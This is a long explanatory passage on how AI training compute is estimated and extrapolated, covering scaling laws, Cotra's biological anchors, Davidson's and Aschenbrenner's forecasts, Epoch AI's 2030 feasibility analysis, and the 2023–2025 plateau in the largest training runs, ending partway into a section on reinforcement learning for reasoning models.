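# Training compute growth and the case for short AI timelines

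## What training compute is and how the argument runs

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The counts are so large that people write them in powers of ten, where 2e25 FLOP means 2 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP per second is a measure of chip speed, and it relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres.

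Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and developers have used far more of it every year. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Many people who hold short timelines, the view that AI able to do most human intellectual work is likely within a few years, reach that view by extrapolating this growth.

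### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a vast amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the prediction slightly more accurate. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. It often includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model receives a reward for successful answers or actions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this sequence for GPT-4, with rewards based on human feedback.

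Pretraining can account for almost all of a model's training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its V3 model took 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of input the model can handle, and 5,000, or under 0.2% of the total, for post-training.

"Training compute" normally covers only a model's final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. The difference is large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also says that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run took less. A company's total compute use can therefore grow while its largest run stays the same size.

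### Two ways to estimate a run

OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4, and gave competition and safety as its reasons. For models like this, outsiders have two formulas to work with. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical top speed that goes into useful work. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The formula needs model utilization, which leaves out repeated calculations because they don't train the model any further, rather than hardware utilization, which includes them. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems,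 cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a hardware utilization of 57.8% and a model utilization of 46.2%, partly because the chips recomputed intermediate results that they had not kept in memory.

The other formula starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model does a forward pass, which uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer does two calculations in the backward pass, one for its own parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before, and that each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter, for a total of about six per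 token.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the inputs to both formulas for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25 FLOP. This matches Meta's published figure, but Meta may well have computed it the same way, so the match is a weak check. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at about 400 trillion FLOP per second, a utilization of 41%. Together the chips do about 6.6e18 FLOP per second. At that rate, 3.8e25 FLOP would take about 67 days of uninterrupted work, which is a plausible length for a training run.

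For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count in the second formula is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3e24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would overstate the training compute about 18-fold.

For GPT-4 only the hardware formula is of use, because OpenAI has not published the parameter or token counts. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* works with about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a number that it takes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, at a peak of 0.3e15 FLOP per second each. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. Utilization is a guess, and 40% sits in the middle of the usual range. A day has 86,400 seconds, so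 for 90 days:

24,000 × 0.3e15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

With 100 days the result is 2.5e25. Both are near the usual estimate of 2e25.

Rumours put the number of chips between 20,000 and 25,000. Taking the low end of every input (20,000 chips, 30% utilization, 90 days) gives 1.4e25 FLOP, and taking the high end (25,000 chips, 50%, 100 days) gives 3.2e25. This narrow range depends on the secondhand reports being roughly right. Epoch AI classes its own GPT-4 estimate as "Speculative", a label with a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 31 in either direction.

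When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. These estimates can't serve as evidence that compute improves benchmark scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from any analysis of that relationship.

### Why the number format matters

The peak speed in the hardware formula depends on how the chip represents numbers. The BF16 format uses 16 bits for each number and FP8 uses eight. FP8 is less precise, but the chip can process about twice as many FP8 numbers per second. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Both values assume sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications in a network with a suitable pattern of zeros. Estimates of training compute should use the values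 without sparsity, which are half as large, about 990 trillion and 1,979 trillion. A figure of 1,979 trillion can therefore mean BF16 with sparsity or FP8 without it, and a reader who mistakenly uses a value that assumes sparsity will double the estimate.

A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilization for 100 days delivers about 3.4e26 FLOP in BF16, or about 6.8e26 in FP8 at the same utilization.

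In FP8 the cluster processes twice as many tokens, or the same number with a model twice as large, and the 6 × parameters × tokens formula counts the additional operations regardless of format. Whether each operation is as useful is an open question. DeepSeek trained V3 with FP8 for most of the heavy multiplication and kept the more sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's methods, reports that the relative error stayed under 0.25% when the company compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models. This suggests that an FP8 operation is nearly as useful as a BF16 one, although the comparison did not cover a model of V3's full size.

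Epoch AI's database does not adjust for number format, while Lee compared new data centers with GPT-4 at 16-bit precision throughout so that the figures were comparable. Growth measured from a BF16 run to an FP8 run includes a factor of two from the change of format. To gain that factor again, developers would need an even lower-precision format.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. This error, called the loss, is low when the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, as long as the developer chooses a suitable model size and has enough data.

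The exponent is small, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% from what remains. Reducing the loss at a steady percentage rate therefore takes exponential growth in compute. This is why forecasters count compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and why a pause in the growth of the largest runs would matter so much to them.

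How a developer divides the compute between model size and data also matters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since no reader could predict every next word of a text. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training data. The loss for a given amount of compute, 6ND, is lowest if N and D grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained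 a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla performed better on a large range of tasks, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The constant E is a floor, and the power law applies only to the part of the loss above it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data but acknowledged that the loss had to flatten eventually. OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

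But users care about a model's abilities, and the step from loss to ability is weaker. Meta's team noted that existing scaling laws typically predict only loss. It used compute to predict the probability that a model gives to the correct answers on a benchmark, and then used that probability to predict the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. OpenAI had similar success with coding problems, which it grouped by difficulty. It predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, but GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group, and OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some capabilities remain hard to predict. These forecasts were all for known tests with known answers, unlike most human intellectual work, and no scaling law gives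 the loss at which a model could do that work.

### The argument in five premises

The case for short timelines from compute growth runs as follows.

1. The largest training runs are growing fast again.
2. Each tenfold increase in training compute still buys a worthwhile gain in ability.
3. The money for larger runs will keep coming until they reach the scale that AI able to do most human intellectual work requires.
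4. The chips will keep coming until then.
5. The power and the sites will keep coming until then.

The conclusion is that such AI is likely within a few years. This follows only if money, chips and power also allow training at the required scale in that time.

Without the first premise, there is no trend to extend. That premise includes the word "again" because the largest runs appeared to stall after GPT-4. A fivefold average since 2020 doesn't show whether growth is fast now, because a six-year average can hide a pause. A forecaster who gives up this premise may still expect rapid progress from better algorithms or from more compute for inference (running a model after training), but that would be a different argument and would need its own evidence.

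If the second premise fails, developers build the larger models but the results disappoint. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that, in this case, people who expected human-level AI soon mainly because of pretraining, and who now believe pretraining has stalled, should move strongly away from short timelines. They need not return fully to what they believed before scaling took off, because algorithms and inference have delivered more than expected. One commenter on the essay recalled that scaling laws were the best argument for short timelines in 2020, so many people could be in this position.

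Data is part of the second premise too. By the scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as many tokens, and a developer who can't find them gets less improvement for the money. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, estimated that the data available by 2030 would support training runs of between 6e28 and 2e32 FLOP. That range spans a factor of more than 3,000, so it gives little indication of when data would begin to limit training.

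Most of the growth comes from rising spending, the subject of the third premise. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2, which roughly matches the fivefold annual growth in training compute, though the periods differ slightly. If spending on the largest runs stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.49 times a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at the current pace.

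There also have to be enough chips to buy. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year by Epoch AI's count, half the rate of the largest training runs. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer or using a bigger share of the world's chips for one run, but that share can't pass 100%. If the fourth premise failed, extra spending would push up chip prices, or a company would have to take chips from its paying customers and its own experiments.

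A failure of the fifth premise would probably be milder and take the form of a delay. Chips need a powered building before they can train anything, and Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. For a run that needs a new site of that size in late 2028, construction would have to begin around late 2026.

These premises are linked. Whichever of money, chips and power is scarcest limits the size of the largest run. Investors pay for larger runs because they expect better models, so if the second premise visibly failed, the third would probably fail soon after.

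Nobody knows how much training compute it would take to build AI that can do most human intellectual work. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of between 1e29 and 5e30 FLOP by 2030. The lower figure is 5,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, or a little under four tenfold increases. The argument is strong for someone who believes such AI is three tenfold increases beyond GPT-4, but someone who believes it is eight away can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. If a premise fails, that removes one reason to think such AI is close, but it doesn't show that it is far off.

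## 2018 to 2024: Growth in training compute becomes a forecast

### A growth rate without a date

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, an analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year and more than a 300,000-fold increase in total. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law (the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip), would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

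Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute from published descriptions of well-known systems, from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet to the 2017 Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted its operations. Otherwise they used the hardware formula, usually assuming a utilization of one third. They could use both methods for AlexNet, and the results differed by only 7%. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters in a 300,000-fold rise.

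OpenAI concluded that chips had improved, but that most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the trend had room to continue for several more years. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but it did not predict when any kind of AI would arrive.

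Training compute did not keep growing tenfold a year. At 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5e23 FLOP. Tenfold annual growth from late 2017 would have brought the largest run to about 6e25 FLOP by mid-2020. The largest model at that point was GPT-3, which took 3e23 FLOP according to a 2024 Epoch AI study of compute growth, so the extrapolation was about 200 times too high. This was partly because the trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of its compute on simulated games that generated its training data. Epoch AI excludes it from its preferred trend as an outlier.

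### What the scaling laws added

Amodei and Hernandez had measured only an input, training compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a formula relating compute to a result, the model's prediction loss. With their exponent, fourfold growth in compute each year would cut the loss by about 7% a year. They gave no date either, but developers now had a reason to expect larger training runs to produce better models.

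The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 affected forecasts in two opposite ways. It let developers train a better model with the same compute, but it raised the compute estimates of forecasters who start from a required model size, such as one based on the size of the human brain. A model 100 times larger needs about 500 times the compute under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, but 10,000 times under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, which requires more training data.

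### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasting when AI will reach human level from the growth of compute requires an estimate of how much compute is needed, and forecasters had long based that estimate on the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 moved his date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s.

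*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced a model of when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and separately how much compute a developer could afford in each future year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the calculation.

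Nobody could measure the requirement, so she spread her probability over six guesses at how much compute "trained" the human brain.

| Anchor | What the training is assumed to match | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power and feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
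| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

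Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. Each multiplies the compute that the model uses per "subjective second" (the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second) by the number of subjective seconds in its training. That number depends on how many examples the model needs, which Cotra took from scaling laws, and on how long each example is. She called this length the effective horizon length and defined it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be the length of a sentence for a true-or-false question, but it could be years for a skill such as running a company. Cotra named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

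To estimate when the required compute would become affordable, she extrapolated three trends. The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest run grows quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After 2025, these trends together increase affordable effective compute about 2.5 times a year, so each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the result by about two and a half years. Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one delays it by about 13 years, and by more once prices and spending reach their limits.

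The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute a developer could afford by that year. The model gave about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought these probabilities were too high for early years, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for later years, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

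### The objection that the requirement is a guess

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so the comparison with the brain rules out very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

Defenders of the report conceded much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still valued the method for setting bounds. A reader who commented on Cotra's draft argued that the framework assumes almost nothing, since anyone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a different trend. That is true of the framework, but the objection still holds because the date then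 comes from a distribution the forecaster supplied.

A better reply is that the result doesn't depend much on the odder anchors. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. A forecaster who keeps only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same date. This answers the objection to Cotra's use of nematodes as a stand-in for the average ancestor in the evolution anchor, but the central anchor still has no independent check.

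Growth since 2020 has been faster than Cotra forecast. Alexander draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Crox found that physical compute grew 3.6 times a year and that better algorithms made each unit of compute three times as useful each year, for a combined growth of 10.7 times a year. Cotra had expected about 3.6 times a year for both together. If the target is ten orders of magnitude away, reaching it would take 18 years at Cotra's rate and 10 at the rate Crox found.

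Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for an image benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained yet. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input. By 2022 she had moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040.

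Observations have therefore corrected half of the model, but its compute requirement is still a judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that independent institutions stress-test such models and compare their predictions with outcomes.

### Davidson adds AI that does research

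Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's estimate of the training compute needed for transformative AI but made two main changes to how he modeled progress toward that level. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) replaces fixed rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms with rates that depend on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable. It also assumes that AI systems will take over part of the research before they can perform every task.

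To model this, Davidson needed to know how much AI could do at each level of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He weighted tasks by the wages people earn for them, and counted AI as able to do a task if a company could profitably use it for that task after less than a year of adjustment. His median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of these tasks would need 10,000 times less, or 1e32 FLOP, and interpolated between the two. In the model, as effective compute rises, AI does more of the work on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

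Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). This is ten years earlier than Cotra's median. Davidson's requirement is higher than her medium-horizon anchor, but the faster growth in his model more than offsets this.

The *Takeoff speeds update* of February 2025 moved the date to 2030. Inputs had grown faster than Davidson assumed, and surveys and tests suggested that AI could already automate 1–10% of AI research tasks. The update treated this as evidence that the requirement was lower than he had thought. Earlier estimates of the requirement had relied only on comparisons with the brain, while this one also used observations of what AI could do. But the step from a few per cent of tasks to all of them still depends on the model's assumed relationship between compute and automation. That assumption, which includes the 10,000-fold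 gap, is as much a guess as Cotra's anchors.

### Epoch AI measures the trend again

By 2024 there was enough data to estimate the growth rate better than OpenAI had. In a study that year, Epoch AI recommended a figure of four to five times a year. Compute for notable models had grown 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. For frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest at release, the rate was 5.3 times a year, but it had slowed to about 4.2 after 2018. Compute for language models had grown 9.5 times a year since mid-2017. Epoch AI attributed this faster growth to language models catching up with the frontier of AI as a whole, because growth for the largest of them slowed to about five times a year once they reached that frontier in 2020.

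The reason growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018 is uncertain. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs passed about 1e22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters.

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and 4e25 to 8e25 by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, fall within these ranges. The check is lenient because the growth rates come from data that includes these years. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have used a rate between three and seven times a year, which gives about 7e24 to 7e25 FLOP for the largest training run of March 2023.

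### Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used these trends to make the best-known case for AGI arriving in the 2020s. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) starts from the jump between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He attributed the jump to three causes.

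Training compute had grown by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and more efficient algorithms had added the equivalent of another one or two. Aschenbrenner called the third cause "unhobbling", the removal of practical handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, training with human feedback turned a text predictor into a usable chatbot, and tools and step-by-step reasoning let it solve harder problems. He counted unhobbling as a gain on top of his total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude.

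He then projected each cause forward to the end of 2027. He expected two to three more orders of magnitude from compute and one to three from algorithms, for a total of three to six and a best guess of about five. Unhobbling would turn chatbots into agents that work on a computer like a remote colleague. He argued that another jump of the same size made it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His compute forecast was not aggressive for the time, since Epoch AI's growth estimate of four to five times a year gives about three orders of magnitude from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

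The count of orders of magnitude doesn't require an estimate of the compute needed for human-level work, so the complaint about Cotra's anchors doesn't apply in the same form. The count relies instead on the assumptions that an equal number of orders of magnitude produces an equal step in ability, and that one more step up from a "smart high-school student" reaches a researcher. School grades are a loose measure of a system that knew far more than any student but failed at simple tasks.

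### The objection that lower loss need not mean the abilities that matter

Scaling laws predict only a lower loss. A larger model could achieve that by learning more facts and phrasing, and still be unable to plan and carry out a month of research.

Aschenbrenner's evidence was the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. As the models got better at prediction, they also learned to translate, program and take exams, and people who expected the next model to disappoint were mostly wrong. This is a good reason to expect more new abilities as loss falls, but no one can predict from it which abilities will appear or at what loss.

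Cotra and Davidson had given a more useful answer by estimating how much compute the objection would add. If skills with slow feedback have to come from training with slow feedback, next-word prediction won't produce them, and Cotra's compute requirement moves from her short-horizon anchor towards her long-horizon anchor, which is five orders of magnitude higher. Davidson noted that some tasks should be much easier for AI than others, including those that resemble next-word prediction and those whose answers are easy to check. Even among language benchmarks, he expected models to solve some with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. Five extra orders of magnitude take about five years at the growth rates Crox reports, and nine at the slower rate Cotra expected. The objection then delays the forecast without refuting it, unless this kind of training never produces some necessary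 ability.

Alexander thinks the shortest horizons are already ruled out, because models complete tasks that take people an hour and human-level AI has not arrived. But the length of task a model can complete differs from the length of feedback its training required. A model trained on short examples may do long tasks well, which would favour the anchors that require less training compute.

### Whether the trend could reach 2030

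All these forecasts assumed that developers would be physically able to keep making training runs larger. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year through 2030. It estimated the supply of each necessary input and calculated the largest training run that supply would allow. It measured chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing capacity.

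| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Chip networks of 2024 | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was trained on 16,000 chips, which needed about 1,700 watts each with networking and cooling, or 27 megawatts in all. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, the switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or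 6 gigawatts. A single campus probably couldn't supply that much, so the run might have to be spread over several sites.

The range for data is wide because, under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, compute rises with the square of the number of tokens. A 50-fold uncertainty in usable text, images and video therefore becomes a roughly 3,000-fold uncertainty in the size of the training run.

Latency limits training speed, and more money can't easily remove that limit. A model's layers have to run one after another, and each training step has to wait for the previous one. Developers can process more tokens per step, but beyond a certain number, each extra token helps less. A larger model also needs more steps, so at some size a training run would take too many months. Epoch AI estimated that this limit is well above those set by power and chips.

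Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint and chips the next. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI suggested that the advance in ability might be as drastic as the earlier one, but it gave no date for human-level AI. It also did not fully analyze whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars that the run would require.

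## 2023 to 2025: The largest runs stall while models improve

Within months of these forecasts, news outlets were declaring the trend over. By the end of 2024 no company had released a model that was clearly a generation ahead of GPT-4, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet benchmark scores rose faster in this period than before it. This complicates the second premise, that each tenfold increase in training compute still produces a worthwhile gain. Either the largest runs had stopped growing and something else was driving progress, or they had kept growing and their results had disappointed.

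### Which runs stalled

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis and uncertainty | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
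| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | Secondhand reports on chips and training time | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Benchmark scores; average error a factor of 2.2 | 129 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | 1.6 | Remarks on its cost; 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 or about 2e26 | 3 or 10 | Benchmark scores for the lower figure | 138 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 22 | Labelled "High-precision" by Epoch AI | 139 |
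| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 7 | Speculative; probably 5e25 to 2e26 | 143 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 24 | Vague company statements | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure | | Very likely below GPT-4.5 | 150 |

The record for training compute kept rising, but unevenly. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, which is equivalent to fivefold growth a year. In between, Google's Gemini Ultra held the record at 5e25 FLOP for over a year. Grok 4 then used less than 10% more compute than Grok 3. If the record had grown steadily at five times a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about 9e26 FLOP by the time Grok 4 appeared. Grok 4 used 5e26, which is closer to fourfold growth a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range of four to six times a year for the trend.

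Training compute grew far more slowly among the best models. By Epoch AI's count, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is a growth rate of at most 1.55 times a year, about the rate at which chip performance per dollar has grown since 2023, so developers hardly had to raise their spending on a final training run.

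The largest models were no longer necessarily the best. Grok 3 used perhaps 14 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, but scored almost three points lower.

The table gives two figures for GPT-4.5, and the higher one is better. Epoch AI inferred the lower one from benchmark scores. A model that gained little from a huge run would get a low estimate this way, so the figure can't show whether GPT-4.5 made good use of its compute. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI elsewhere expects it to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4.

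The estimates for Grok 4 are also slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. At the chips' full BF16 speed, those hours would yield 8.8e26 FLOP, so the estimated total of 5e26 implies 57% utilization. That is above the usual 30–50%, and RL tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. xAI may have used FP8 for part of the work, or the true total may be somewhat lower.

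### Why developers held back

Each full step in OpenAI's GPT series had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 2e27 FLOP, and nobody had enough chips in one place for such a run. GPT-4's cluster of about 24,000 A100s had a peak speed of about 7e18 FLOP per second. A large cluster in 2023 might have had 30,000 H100s, making it about four times as fast. Clusters of 100,000 H100s, 14 times as fast as GPT-4's, began operating only in late 2024. Pretraining takes months and is followed by post-training, so the models released in 2024 were trained on clusters from 2023 or earlier.

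OpenAI got around the limit for GPT-4.5 by spreading the run over several clusters. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the extra compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

Even a company with enough chips for a larger training run had to take them from paying customers and researchers. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Using around half the company's chips for three months, he said, "would be pretty irresponsible". Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to the media reports behind Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Josh You also said that a hundredfold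 larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he thought unrealistic. One every three years would require about fivefold annual growth.

A larger model also costs more each time someone uses it. A model with ten times the active parameters does ten times the arithmetic for every token. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Very large models were also slow, partly because the chips of the time had too little fast memory. This is a particular problem in RL, where the model has to generate millions of attempts during training.

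RL had also begun to offer similar gains for much less money. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, in a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models on problems whose answers a program can check. In most of the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems. The training algorithm then makes the attempts that beat the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

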